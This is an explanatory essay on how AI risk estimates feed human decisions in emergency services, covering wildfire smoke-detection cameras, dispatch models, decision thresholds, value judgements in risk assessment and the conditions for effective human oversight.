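# Human decision authority over AI risk estimates in high-stakes operations

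## Risk estimates in emergency operations

Emergency services act on poor information. What looks like smoke may be dust, and a caller may not be able to tell whether the person on the floor is breathing. AI systems now supply some of the missing information. Some scan mountain ranges for smoke, and researchers have trained others to recognise cardiac arrest from an emergency call or to forecast where a fire will spread. These systems produce risk estimates, which are statements of how likely or how severe a harm is, given as a probability, score, rank, colour or alert. For the most part, people still hold decision authority, which is the recognised power to decide what will be done and the practical ability to use that power.

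### One fire, from camera to crew

One afternoon in March 2026, software flagged possible smoke on a camera feed from Arizona's Coconino National Forest. Human analysts reviewed the images, ruled out cloud and dust, and alerted the state's forestry agency and its largest electric utility, Arizona Public Service. Crews contained the blaze, named the Diamond Fire, before it grew past 7 acres (2.8 hectares). The Associated Press reported the incident in *Wildfire-prone states are using AI for early detection*, published in the Los Angeles Times.

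The software made the first estimate, that a patch of the picture was probably smoke. Long before that afternoon, someone had to decide how high the detector's score must be to trigger an alert. The analysts then used the same cameras to make their own estimate of whether the patch was smoke, and decided to pass the alert on. If they had taken the plume for dust, the agencies would have heard nothing from the camera. Once it was settled that something was burning, the forestry agency had to decide whether to send anyone, how many people to send, and with what equipment. The utility had to consider whether to shut off power lines. Its supervisor of fire science, Cindy Kobold, explains in KBIA's *AI is watching for wildfire across the drought-stricken West* (2026) that a closer look at a fire helps the company make that judgment. The leader of the crew on the ground had to estimate where the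 fire would run next and decide where to stop it.

The Diamond Fire's size of 7 acres is weaker evidence for the value of early detection than it seems, because many small wildfires end quickly however they are reported. The National Interagency Fire Center's *Incident Management and Response* (2023), a chapter of the US federal fire standards, describes the simplest class of fire as one that two to six firefighters generally contain within the first burning period. Nobody knows how far the Diamond Fire would have spread if a passing driver had reported it an hour later.

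### Who decides

People who are not at the scene usually make the first decisions in an emergency. A call-taker questions the caller and a dispatcher chooses what to send, though in many centres one person does both jobs. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) describes how dispatchers on medical calls judge the patient's condition from what the caller tells them, set the priority, allocate ambulances and give instructions until help arrives. Rating a patient's priority too low may delay the ambulance, and rating too many patients too high may leave no ambulance for the next call.

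At the scene, authority passes to the incident commander, the person in charge of the response. FEMA's *Incident Commander*, a training page from the US emergency management agency, gives a single commander sole responsibility, within the limits of that person's authority, for setting the objectives. Federal fire standards require every wildfire, whatever its size, to have a commander. The first qualified person to arrive takes command and keeps it until someone qualified for the fire's complexity takes over. The commander assesses the situation, develops strategy and tactics, and orders and releases crews.

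An agency administrator delegates this authority to the commander, who answers to the administrator for everything done on the incident and must keep objectives within the delegation. When several agencies or large fires compete for the same aircraft, the administrators can set up a coordination group to rank the fires and allot scarce resources. The team on site still runs each fire. British guidance is similar. *Decision-making*, from the National Fire Chiefs Council (NFCC), notes that the control room and other agencies are also making decisions, and holds commanders accountable for what they chose to do or not to do.

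Who receives an AI estimate therefore depends on what is being estimated. A smoke alert goes to a dispatcher. A forecast of fire spread would be most useful to an incident commander, and a ranking of fires by danger would go to a coordination group, whose members may be far from all of the fires.

### What AI estimates in 2026

Smoke detection is the use most clearly beyond the research stage. The University of California San Diego runs the ALERTCalifornia camera network with funding and oversight from Cal Fire, the state's firefighting agency. The network had 1,211 cameras in 2025 (Rogers, *Over 1,000 AI cameras help spot Calif. wildfires*) and nearly 1,300 by August 2026 (Mori 2026, *The first five minutes*). Mori's article comes from Microsoft, which helped improve the network's smoke-detection software. Each camera makes a full turn every two minutes and takes twelve pictures each time.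 When the software finds a likely plume, it draws a red box around it and notifies a dispatch centre. According to KESQ's *How firefighters are leveraging artificial intelligence technology to detect wildfires*, a person then locates the suspected smoke and judges whether it is a fire, using other cameras, heat-detecting satellites and, if needed, people on the ground.

At 2.33 am on 6 July 2025, the system posted an alert for a fire near Auburn, east of Sacramento. Nobody had called 911. The command centre in Grass Valley verified the alert and sent engines, and the crews put the fire out before it spread beyond a patch 30 feet square.

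Pano AI, a San Francisco company, sells a similar service. It has cameras in 17 US states and parts of Australia and Canada, and charges around $50,000 a year for each. Arizona Public Service is a customer. Henry (2026), in *On the watch for Arizona wildfires*, which KBIA republished from the radio station WBUR, reports that the state's utilities operate over 70 cameras and that its forestry agency has installed another seven. Pano's chief executive, Sonia Kastner, told Henry that a person reviews every alert before the company sends it out. In California a public dispatch or intelligence centre makes the first human check, whereas at Pano an analyst outside the fire service can stop an alert before it reaches the customer by judging that a plume is dust.

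Cal Fire's jurisdiction had 7,553 wildfires in 2024. The cameras detected 1,668 of them, or 22 per cent, and Rogers reports that 636 of those detections came before any 911 call. On these figures, the AI is "actually beating 911 calls", as the network's founder, Neal Driscoll, puts it, for about one wildfire in twelve. Those may well be the fires that matter most, since they tend to start at night or far from any road, but people still report most fires by telephone. For 2025, Cal Fire reports that the cameras detected 915 fires before the public did. Pano reports that it detected 725 wildfires in the United States that year. Axios' *AI's growing role in wildfire response* gives a national total of 77,850, citing the federal coordination centre.

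Terrain explains part of the shortfall, since cameras cannot see through mountains or into the bottom of a canyon. *Rapid drone-based wildfire detection at a fraction of current prevention spending* (2026), which argues for drones as an alternative, calculated what share of 817 fires in 2024 California's cameras could have caught if they never missed a fire within range. They would have caught 49.8 per cent with a range of 10 kilometres and 92.8 per cent with an optimistic range of 32 kilometres.

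Work on emergency medical calls is at an earlier stage. Lee and colleagues searched for studies from January 2021 to August 2026 and found 18. Eleven were about recognising or classifying the patient's condition, including three on detecting cardiac arrest during the call. Five were about dispatch, such as which request to serve first or which route an ambulance should take. At least one system had been put into live use, because one study analysed its errors after implementation. But most of the studies built a model on past records and tested it on other past records, and the only two randomised trials showed no consistent improvement in dispatch.

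For decades, fire agencies have used conventional fire-spread models based on equations for wind, slope and fuel. Newer AI forecasts are mostly still in research. A group at George Mason University is building one that would predict where a fire will burn and which communities its smoke will reach, and hopes to have it in operation in three years. At the University of Washington, Léonard Boussioux and colleagues predict how several fires would develop under different levels of suppression, then use a mathematical model to recommend where to send crews. Their paper has not yet passed peer review. Unlike a smoke alert, a recommendation about crews already includes a judgment about what to save first.

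Predicting flashover, the moment when nearly everything combustible in a room ignites at once, would clearly be useful in a burning building. Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology have trained models to forecast it from heat detector readings. They relied largely on simulated fires because burning thousands of real houses to collect data is impractical. The models are research prototypes.

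### How good an estimate is

"Accurate" can mean several things, and measures of accuracy differ widely when the danger is rare. In an invented example, a detector examines 100,100 camera scenes, 100 of which contain real smoke.

| | Real smoke | No smoke | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 90 | 1,000 | 1,090 |
| No alert | 10 | 99,000 | 99,010 |
| Total | 100 | 100,000 | 100,100 |

The 1,000 alerts raised when there was no smoke are false alarms, and the 10 plumes without an alert are misses. Sensitivity, the share of real dangers that the system detects, is 90 per cent (90 out of 100). Specificity, the share of harmless cases that it leaves unflagged, is 99 per cent (99,000 out of 100,000). Despite these high rates, the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that turn out to be real, is only about 8 per cent (90 out of 1,090). Before looking at an alert, a dispatcher should therefore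 expect that it is probably a false alarm.

The detector is working as designed. Clear scenes outnumber smoky ones a thousand to one, so 1 per cent of the clear scenes swamps 90 per cent of the smoky ones. If p is the share of scenes that contain real smoke, then

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × p) ÷ [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

As p shrinks, sensitivity × p falls in proportion, while the false-alarm term hardly changes. On a test set that is half smoke and half clear sky, the same detector would have a positive predictive value of about 99 per cent. At one plume per thousand clear scenes, its builders would have to raise specificity to 99.91 per cent, cutting false alarms from 1,000 to 90, to make an alert as likely to be true as false.

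The odds are worse than that in real networks. California's cameras record 10 million images a day, while an average of about twenty new wildfires a day start in Cal Fire's jurisdiction. If the software wrongly flagged one image in a thousand, it would produce 10,000 false flags a day. It removes many false flags by comparing camera angles before it sends an alert, and its developers had to train it to ignore steam from a geothermal field in Sonoma County. Still, none of the counts of fires found comes with a count of false alerts, so nobody can calculate a positive predictive value from them.

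Benchmark scores need the same caution. *AI4Fire* (2026) tested six general-purpose AI models on 112 frames with wildfire smoke and 112 without. The models detected between 51 and 64 per cent of the smoke when given a single frame, and between 55 and 74 per cent when also given a reference frame. Their false-alarm rates on clear frames ranged from zero to 6 per cent. A 6 per cent rate would be far too high for a mountaintop camera, because almost all of its frames would be clear, compared with half in this test. The zero rate is also weak evidence, because a system with a true false-alarm rate of 1 per cent has a better than one-in-three chance of making no errors on a hundred clear frames.

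Operators who lower the decision threshold, here the score above which an alert goes out, catch more fires but also get more false alarms. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) set the thresholds of two small detectors so that they would miss no more than 5 per cent of images with fire or smoke. Both met the target overall, but they caught only about 92 and 91 per cent of images with smoke alone. Easier images with visible flames made up the difference. Faint smoke is often the first sign of a fire, so the satisfactory average hid a weakness where early warning matters most. The false alarms included a forest in fog, clouds over mountains and a warm wall lamp in a bedroom. No threshold could catch some of the missed images, which is why very strict targets brought many false alarms.

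An analyst who sees only the software's alerts can remove false ones but cannot find fires the software missed. If an analyst in the invented example inspects all 1,090 alerts, rejects 950 of the false ones and wrongly dismisses 2 of the real ones, the fire agency receives 88 real alerts and 50 false ones. The positive predictive value rises from 8 to 64 per cent. This takes 1,090 inspections and adds two missed fires to the ten plumes the software had already missed.

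The last measure is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a system puts the chance of cardiac arrest at 20 per cent on each of a hundred calls, about twenty of those calls should involve one. A system can rank calls correctly and still be badly calibrated, for instance if all its probabilities are twice as high as they should be. This is harmless if dispatchers use the probabilities only to decide who comes first, but it does a good deal of harm when a dispatcher weighs the stated chance against the consequences of sending the last free ambulance. Lee and colleagues found that none of the 11 model-development studies in their review had assessed calibration or tested its model on independent data from elsewhere.

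Even a perfect detector would have left most of the decisions about the Diamond Fire still to be made. Patrick Roberts of RAND, a research organisation, told the Associated Press that accurate detection does not settle whether to send help immediately or keep watching, where to send it, or whether to consider evacuation. Jason Fallon of the US Wildland Fire Service told Axios that fire officials remain in control of strategy, partly because a model may lack local facts, such as which residents have no car. These statements describe how agencies divide the work in 2026, and some of the reasons for that division may last longer than others. Analysts check smoke alerts because false alarms waste crews' time, a reason that weakens as detectors improve. A commander's authority to send people towards a fire may rest on reasons that better detection would not affect. Whether a person should decide,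 and why, is therefore a separate question for each step from the camera alert to the dispatch of a crew.

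## The difference between estimating a risk and deciding what to do

Suppose a forecaster tells an incident commander that a fire has a 10 per cent chance of reaching a village by nightfall. The commander cannot decide whether to evacuate based on this number alone. She also has to know what else she could do, and how bad it would be to evacuate unnecessarily or to leave people in the fire's path.

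A risk estimate gives only the likelihood or severity of a harm. A decision selects one of the available actions, and justifying it requires the probabilities, the list of actions and the worth of each outcome. Krasuski (2015), in *Conditions for Normative Decision Making at the Fire Ground*, arranged these elements in a table for fire commanders. Each row is a state the fire might be in, with its probability where available, each column is a decision open to the commander, and each cell holds the result of that decision in that state. Krasuski meant the table to separate gathering information from deciding, and proposed that software fill it in from sensors, building plans and fire models. Even with a complete table, someone still has to judge whether "family rescued, two firefighters burned" is worse than "family lost, crew unhurt".

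### The threshold rule

In the simplest case, the commander can evacuate the village or leave people where they are, and the fire reaches the village with probability p.

| | Fire reaches the village | Fire does not reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Evacuate | 0 | C_false |
| Do not evacuate | C_miss | 0 |

C_false is the extra harm of a needless evacuation compared with staying put: road accidents, frail people moved from their beds, lost work, and residents who may ignore the next order. C_miss is the extra harm of leaving people in place when the fire arrives, compared with having moved them out. Each column measures only how much worse one choice is than the other, so the zeros do not mean that a justified evacuation does no harm.

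The usual principle is to choose the action with the best expected result. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, calls it the Bayes criterion, and he points out that a choice between two actions requires only the ratios of such differences. The expected loss from evacuating is (1 − p) × C_false and the expected loss from staying is p × C_miss. The commander should therefore evacuate when

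p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false

and, collecting the terms in p, when

p > C_false ÷ (C_false + C_miss)

The right-hand side is the decision threshold. The threshold is 1 ÷ 51, or about 2 per cent, if a missed evacuation is 50 times as bad as a needless one, and 1 ÷ 6, or about 17 per cent, if it is 5 times as bad.

At 10 per cent, a commander who accepts the first ratio evacuates and one who accepts the second waits, but neither has misjudged the fire. The first may be responsible for a village with a single narrow road out, and the second for a town whose hospital patients would suffer badly from a move. They might also be responsible for the same town and disagree about how much disruption to thousands of people is worth a small chance of saving a few lives, which a better forecast would not resolve.

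The threshold also depends on which actions are available. In the 50-to-1 case, let a needless evacuation count as one unit of harm. Suppose the commander can also warn residents to pack and be ready, a needless warning causes 0.2 units of harm, and a warning prevents 60 per cent of the harm if the fire arrives. The commander should then do nothing if the probability of the fire arriving is below about 0.7 per cent, warn between 0.7 and 3.8 per cent, and evacuate above that. Adding the warning option nearly doubles the evacuation threshold.

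Poor calibration can have the same effect as a change in values. If software doubles every probability, an agency that evacuates at a stated 2 per cent is evacuating when the actual risk is 1 per cent. It is acting as if a missed evacuation were 99 times as bad as a needless one, a ratio that perhaps nobody in the agency would defend.

Sometimes no probability is worth trusting. For such cases, Jeffrey discusses the statistician Abraham Wald's minimax criterion, which is to choose the action whose worst result is least bad. The worst result of evacuating is a needless evacuation, so a commander who followed the criterion would evacuate for every fire, however remote. Jeffrey considers this too cautious as a general policy, though he grants that extreme caution is sometimes right and that nobody has explained when. An agency that cannot evacuate for every fire needs at least a rough estimate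 of the risk.

### Whether an estimate can be free of values

The threshold rule suggests that AI can supply p and people can supply the costs. Philosophers of science have debated since the 1950s whether anyone can divide the work so cleanly.

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists cannot avoid making value judgments in their work. Accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of their job, he says, and because evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how serious a mistake would be. We would demand much more evidence before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner thought scientists should make these value judgments openly.

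Jeffrey rejected the first premise. A test may make it highly probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. Whether that probability is high enough depends on who will receive the vaccine. A vet might reasonably give a pet monkey vaccine from a batch that a doctor would not give to a child, so a scientist who simply declares the batch safe or unsafe cannot serve them both. Even the stricter standard would be wrong for the monkey. The scientist should report the probability and let the doctor and the vet each weigh the consequences of a mistake.

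Rudner had anticipated this argument. He wrote that a scientist who reports that the probability is p accepts the hypothesis that it is p, so the same problem arises. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either. He admitted that his view needed a satisfactory theory of how evidence supports probabilities and that it did not resemble ordinary science, since textbooks print Maxwell's equations without a probability attached. He thought these difficulties might defeat his own view but could not make Rudner's tenable.

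Jeffrey's answer applies better to a single AI output than to the whole system. A program that outputs "0.10" gives a probability without accepting a hypothesis. But whoever decided that the program was reliable enough to install in a control room had to judge how much testing was enough, given what would happen if the probabilities were wrong. This is Rudner's question about whether the evidence is strong enough, and assigning a probability to the program's reliability does not answer it.

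Douglas (2000) argues in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* that value judgments enter research earlier, because the consequences of error matter when scientists choose a method, characterise their data and interpret results. One of her examples is research on dioxin, a toxic chemical. Over 14 years, three groups examined liver slides from the same exposed rats and reached different results because they applied different standards for calling a lesion cancerous, according to a set of study notes, *Douglas on choices and values in science*. A strict standard reduces false positives but may miss real cancers, which makes dioxin look less dangerous. A regulator who received only the final probability could not undo that choice by picking a cautious threshold afterwards.

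People who prepare training data for smoke detectors face a similar choice. If they label a faint grey smudge on a ridge as haze, the detector will tend to give low scores to faint grey smudges, including any that are the start of a fire. A defender of Jeffrey could suggest that developers report results under both labelling standards, which would suit a regulator with months to read the report, but a dispatcher with a minute to look at a screen needs one answer. Steele similarly argues, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, that people who advise governments have to make value judgments for practical reasons, partly because of the form in which they must communicate their results. An adviser who condenses a range of probabilities into "no cause for alarm" has judged some risk to be tolerable, and may have to defend that judgment, as Italian scientists did in court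 after the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake.

US regulators faced the same problem in practice. In 1983 the National Research Council, which advises the federal government, published *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*. It defined risk assessment as using facts to describe the health effects of a hazard, and risk management as choosing between regulatory responses in light of economic, social and political concerns. The council asked agencies to keep the two conceptually distinct but did not recommend moving assessment into separate organisations. It acknowledged that assessors must make judgments with policy implications where the science is incomplete.

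An episode at the Environmental Protection Agency shows why this distinction matters. Mayo (1988) recounts that after the change of administration in 1981, a recommendation on formaldehyde was waiting for the new administrator's signature. It went unsigned while members of her new staff reassessed the hazard data, erasing some of the highest risk estimates and giving less weight to the studies that had found harm in rats. If the new leadership thought regulation would cost too much, it could have argued publicly for a higher threshold. By changing the estimate instead, the staff made it hard for outsiders to tell whether they disagreed about the evidence or the costs.

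Critics of the separation deny that assessment was ever purely factual. *The Use of Science in Policy-Making*, Douglas's longer study of dioxin research, concludes that risk assessment "cannot be claimed to be value-free" and that the regulatory process should change accordingly. The rat slides support her argument, but it does not excuse what happened to the formaldehyde estimates. Pathologists can publish their standard for a lesion, whether strict or lenient, apply it to every slide and let others apply a different one, whereas nobody can check high estimates that staff have deleted. The distinction between assessing and managing risk is still useful, provided that assessors disclose their own value judgments.

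Wildfire agencies similarly separate estimating a risk from deciding what to do, and they meet the same difficulty. *Decision Making for Wildfires* (Taber, Elenz and Langowski, 2013), a US Forest Service guide, treats assessment and decision as separate steps in a six-step cycle. However, it defines risk as a function of probability, hazard and "values", meaning the things a fire could damage, such as houses, air quality, public support and tourism. An assessor who rates one fire as a higher risk than another may already have weighed a campsite against a water supply, two steps before the formal decision. Under the federal policy that the guide quotes, managers should also consider the cost of either doing or not doing an activity, which are the two costs in the threshold rule.

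### Thresholds and weights inside AI outputs

Most emergency AI systems show a dispatcher or commander an alert, a colour or a place in a ranking rather than a bare probability. Each alert, colour or ranking reflects a choice that somebody has already made.

Rearranging the formula shows that if a calibrated system alerts at a threshold probability t, its operators are treating a miss as (1 − t) ÷ t times as bad as a false alarm. A threshold of 10 per cent implies that a miss is 9 times as bad, and a threshold of 1 per cent implies 99 times. Developers often start from a threshold of 50 per cent, which implies that the two errors are equally bad. Hardly anyone would agree with that for smoke on a mountain at the height of summer, where a false alarm takes a few minutes of an analyst's time. Choosing a tolerable miss rate, such as the 5 per cent limit for the two small detectors described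 earlier, is also a value judgment, even if no one has written down how bad each error is.

A colour scale contains several thresholds. If a dispatcher's screen turns from amber to red at 30 per cent, calls at 29 and 31 per cent look very different, although the patients' risks are almost the same. A ranking may avoid thresholds, but it usually contains weights. Someone must decide how much a house counts before a system can rank a house fire above a grass fire that is more likely to spread. Researchers who tested AI in ambulance dispatch also had to choose an alert threshold or the weights in a score.

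*Risk Is Not the Target* (Caron, Guyeux and colleagues, 2026) shows how much depends on such choices. It compared ways of rating daily wildfire risk from 0 to 4 in the Alpes-Maritimes, the French department around Nice. These included the DFE, an index that experts already issue there in summer, and a set of neural networks trained on past fires, firefighting time and the number of units deployed. The expert index did badly by the usual measures of prediction. It was off by an average of 1.36 levels compared with the number of fires, against 0.31 for the network. But the network's sensitivity to fires was only 12.5 per cent, against 67 per cent for the index.

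Caron and colleagues argue that these measures miss the purpose of a risk scale. Fires start partly by chance, so a dangerous day may pass without one. A fire service mainly wants to know how busy it will be, so each higher level on a good scale goes with more work. To test for this, they estimated the average workload at each level, after allowing for differences between dates and between the department's six weather zones. They then penalised any step up the scale at which the workload fell. They did this for the number of fires, the minutes spent fighting them and the units deployed.

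The expert index passed almost every test. Its only negative score was very small, for firefighting time over single-level steps. The networks did well on small steps but used the high levels so rarely that jumps from the bottom of the scale to the top could not be tested. A scale that almost never reaches 4 is of little use to a fire station, even if it is accurate on quiet days.

The paper acknowledges that the expert index partly causes the deployments that seem to confirm it, because the fire service's own rules require more units on standby when the index rises. Even a die roll would predict deployments well if the service used it to decide how many engines to send. The number of fires and the time spent fighting them are better evidence because they depend less on the index, and the index scored lower on both.

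Choosing workload as the target is also a value judgement. Workload measures the strain on the fire service, which a station officer needs to know when drawing up a rota, but it is a poor guide to harm. A fire that kills a family before the first engine arrives may add little to the day's firefighting minutes. The risk levels rest on choices too. The networks were trained on past workloads divided at the 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles, and a department with fewer engines might sensibly set the top threshold lower. Of the many weightings tried for combining the signals into one score, the one that performed best on the test gave equal weight to the predicted number of fires and the expert index, and none to predicted deployments or firefighting time. A different test could have favoured different weights, and residents would have seen a different number for the same day.

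### Forecasts that depend on what crews do

In the evacuation example, p is the same whichever option the commander chooses, because the fire's path does not depend on whether the villagers leave. Firefighting decisions can change p, because crews try to change where the fire spreads. The probability that the fire will reach the village therefore depends on how many crews are working on it, and an estimate has to specify that number.

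Let p₀ be the probability that the fire reaches the village without a crew and p₁ the probability with one. If L is the loss when it does, and C is the cost of sending the crew, including whatever good it could have done elsewhere, the commander should send it when

(p₀ − p₁) × L > C

Suppose fire A has a 60 per cent chance of reaching a village, and fire B has a 30 per cent chance of reaching a similar one. A crew could cut the chance to 55 per cent at fire A or to 10 per cent at fire B. Fire A is the greater danger, but the crew would do four times as much good at fire B. A commander who set priorities by danger alone would send the crew to the wrong fire.

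Estimating p₁ is hard because no one can watch the same fire burn with and without a crew. Past records are misleading because commanders send more crews to worse fires. *Predictive and Prescriptive AI toward Optimizing Wildfire Suppression* (Boussioux, Jacquillat and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in 8,336 daily records of US wildfires. A simple regression associated more crews with faster fire growth, and a standard machine-learning model also linked extra crews to larger fires over part of the range.

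To correct for this, they used a technique called double machine learning. They used each fire's size, recent growth, weather, terrain and vegetation to predict how much it would grow and how many crews it would normally receive. For each day, they then calculated how far the fire's growth and the number of crews differed from those predictions. They estimated the effect of a crew from the relationship between these two differences. The method works only if the records include everything that influenced both the commander's choice and the fire's growth. If a commander asked for more crews because she saw the wind turning in a canyon, and no weather dataset captured it, the crews will still look less useful than they were.

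The resulting curve slopes downwards, with each extra crew reducing growth by a little less than the one before. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the model was constrained never to predict more growth from more crews. The constraint is sensible, but it means the curve could not have sloped upwards, whatever the data. For fires in 2023 and 2024, which were held out of the training data, the model explained about 29 per cent of the variation in next-day growth.

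These predictions are still estimates, although they already account for the possible actions. An optimisation program turns them into a recommendation. It combines the predicted growth of every fire under every possible number of crews with travel times and rest rules, then searches for the two-week schedule with the smallest total area burned. For northern California in early July 2024, it allocated 21 crews among seven fires and left some of the fires with few crews or none. According to the fire model, such schedules would have saved about 148,000 acres (60,000 hectares) nationally in the summer of 2023, compared with sending no crews. Sending crews to the largest fires first would have saved about 52,000 acres, and sending each crew where it was predicted to do the most immediate good would have saved about 72,000. The comparison supports the point about fires A and B. But the same fire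 model was used to plan the schedules and to score them, so the figures cannot show how many acres a real fire service would save.

Two of the researchers' choices matter a great deal to anyone who might follow such a schedule. The first was to exclude days on which a fire grew by more than 4,000 acres (1,600 hectares), the top 15 per cent, to focus on ordinary active fires and limit reporting errors. They warn that the model does not describe extreme behaviour, yet Boussioux himself told Axios that the hard part is predicting which fire will blow up. Douglas's point applies here, because the decision about which records to keep shapes every later forecast, and no threshold applied afterwards can restore the missing days.

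The other choice is the objective. The program minimises acres burned, so an acre of remote scrub counts as much as an acre of suburb. The Palisades and Eaton fires in Los Angeles County in 2025 burned 37,469 acres, destroyed or damaged 18,315 structures and killed 31 people. Measured by area alone, they count for less than half of the roughly 80,000 acres that Boussioux and colleagues expect the program to save each summer compared with the best simple rule. The researchers say users can choose another objective, such as protecting communities or infrastructure. They also quote the chief of the US Forest Service, who wrote in 2021 that fires threatening communities and infrastructure must come first. If the Forest Service adopted the schedule without changing the objective, it would depart from those priorities.

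### Who should set the thresholds and weights

The people who answer for the consequences should set the trade-offs. For wildfires in the United States, that means the agency administrators who already delegate authority to incident commanders. Before the season, they can decide how many needless evacuations they would accept to avoid one missed evacuation, or how much weight to give a threatened town relative to a forest. An alert that goes out automatically above an agreed probability is then a standing rule that people set in advance. The incident commander should be able to depart from it when the consequences on the day differ from those the rule assumed, for instance because the only road out is closed.

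Developers are badly placed to make these choices alone. A company that sells smoke alerts hears from its customers about every false alarm, but it may never learn of a fire that its software scored just below the threshold. A single threshold also doesn't suit every customer. The forestry agency and the electric utility in Arizona both received the alert about the Diamond Fire, but sending an engine and cutting off power to a town have very different consequences when there is no fire. They are in the same position as Jeffrey's doctor and vet, so ideally each would receive the probability and apply its own threshold.

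People can't review the scores for millions of images a day, so software has to filter them first, and Jeffrey's solution is never fully available. The filter should be set for the most cautious user, because other users can ignore alerts that are too weak for their purposes, but nobody can act on an alert that was never sent. Analysts will get more false alarms as a result, and the agencies that want the extra caution should expect to pay for the extra staff.

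Any threshold implies a ratio between the harm of a miss and the harm of a false alarm, whether or not an official has approved it. Officials may well object that they cannot put a number on this, and few would want to say in public how many needless evacuations a life is worth. It is easier to show an administrator that the present setting implies that a miss is 9 times as bad as a false alarm, and ask whether that seems right, than to ask for a ratio from nothing. The developer's technical task is then to find the score on the local cameras that corresponds to the agreed probability, and to check it again when the cameras or the seasons change. Developers should also disclose the choices that no threshold can correct, such as what counted as smoke in the training images and which fires they left out, so that the agency can reject the system if it disagrees with them.

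## What it takes to hold decision authority

Decision authority consists of formal authority, the recognised power to decide, and real authority, the practical ability to use that power. A person can have one without the other. Suppose an analyst must approve every smoke alert but has four seconds for each. She has formal authority over the alerts, but she will approve nearly all of them. The engineer who set the software's threshold therefore largely determines which alerts go out, even though no agency delegated that power to the engineer.

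### From informing to acting alone

Systems can differ in how much of the work they leave to a person. In this invented example, software handles an emergency call that may be a cardiac arrest.

| The system | What it does | If the dispatcher does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Informs | Shows a 30 per cent chance of cardiac arrest | No ambulance goes |
| Recommends | Suggests sending the nearest ambulance | No ambulance goes |
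| Acts on approval | Prepares the order and sends it once she confirms | No ambulance goes |
| Acts unless stopped | Sends the order after 20 seconds unless she cancels | An ambulance goes |
| Acts alone | Sends the order at once, and she cannot cancel | An ambulance goes |

*A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) uses a finer, ten-level scale and divides the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. California's smoke cameras acquire and analyse images with little human help, but people choose the response and carry it out. The program that schedules fire crews goes one stage further by recommending a decision.

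Agencies that say people remain in control usually mean the last two stages, but automating the first two can determine much of the outcome. Pano's analysts review every alert, but nobody reviews the images that the software leaves unflagged. When a faint plume scores below the threshold, the software has in effect dismissed it without human review.

Baum and Laux argue in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) that the human's role changes in kind between levels 5 and 6 of the ten-level scale, although they are only one step apart. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion "if the human approves", so nothing happens without her. Baum and Laux call this being in the loop and compare her to a gate. At level 6 the computer gives the human "a restricted time to veto before automatic execution", so the decision goes ahead by default and she can only correct it. They call this being on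 the loop and compare her to a switch.

The difference matters most when she is busy, confused or away from her desk. If she doesn't respond, the ambulance is held back in the first arrangement and sent in the second. Which is safer depends on the harms weighed in the threshold rule. If an ambulance is free, sending it by default makes sense, since a needless trip does far less harm than an untreated cardiac arrest. Cutting power to a town by default is harder to defend, because a false alarm could kill someone on a home ventilator.

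Baum and Laux define an overseer as someone with the preparation and the position to monitor a system consciously and to intervene where that would substantially reduce the risk. Being in the loop is not enough for them, because a required signature puts a person in the loop however little thought she gives it. They conclude, from definitions rather than a trial, that a well-prepared person with a veto may protect the public better than one who clicks "approve" all day. They also acknowledge, citing Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 work on the "ironies of automation", that someone who only watches has to stay vigilant without the engagement that comes from doing the work.

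People can also correct a system before or after the event. A supervisor who reads the logs every week can change the settings, though she cannot undo last week's decisions. An agency can set limits in advance, such as with a standing rule. Baum and Laux count these limits as human control only if people can inspect how the system behaves and revise them. A fire agency that chooses its own alert threshold and reviews it after each season therefore has some real authority, even over alerts that go out automatically at night. If it buys a camera service with a threshold it cannot change, it has authority only over the alerts it receives.

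### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, proposed four conditions a person must meet for her oversight to reduce risk. She must have causal power, meaning she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. She must have epistemic access, meaning she knows enough about her situation to recognise a risk and tell which action would reduce it. She must have self-control, so that she can choose any of the actions open to her and follow through. And she must have fitting intentions, which means roughly that she wants to do the job properly.

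Someone whose stop button is broken, or whose organisation routinely ignores her, lacks causal power and has only what Sterz and colleagues call pseudo-options. Someone who oversees a fleet of self-driving cars may lose self-control because the work is so dull that her mind wanders. A racist who oversees university admissions could meet the first three conditions and use them to do harm.

On this account, the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible for an outcome. *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on people overseeing a drone, offers some support. Participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the drone's crash, than participants who had one. The experiment measured how people felt about their role, not whether a meaningful choice prevents crashes.

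Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much power or knowledge is enough, because a factory robot and an admissions tool require different amounts. The conditions are most useful for finding what a particular job lacks.

Suppose software forecasts flashover in a burning house, and the commander outside has ten seconds to confirm its proposal to order the crew out. She has causal power, because the crew will leave if she presses the button. She may well have self-control too, since Sterz and colleagues count even a reflexive grab for a stop button as a decision. She probably lacks knowledge, because in ten seconds she cannot check the heat detectors or find out how the software reached its forecast. But she may already know enough if she has watched the smoke for twenty minutes and has just heard the crew report rising heat, whereas a commander who has just arrived does not. Her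 authority depends at least as much on what she knew before the countdown began as on how long it lasts.

The software's designers also choose what happens if she doesn't press anything. If the proposal lapses, the crew stays in a room that may be about to ignite. An order that takes effect unless she cancels it would protect the crew better, but it could pull them out just before they reach a trapped resident.

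A dispatcher may suspect that a caller's situation is worse than the low priority her software assigned. She is free to upgrade the call but must justify every override in writing. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who have to file a report after an override may hold back when they expect to have no good explanation. This could deter a dispatcher, whose reason is sometimes only that the caller sounded wrong.

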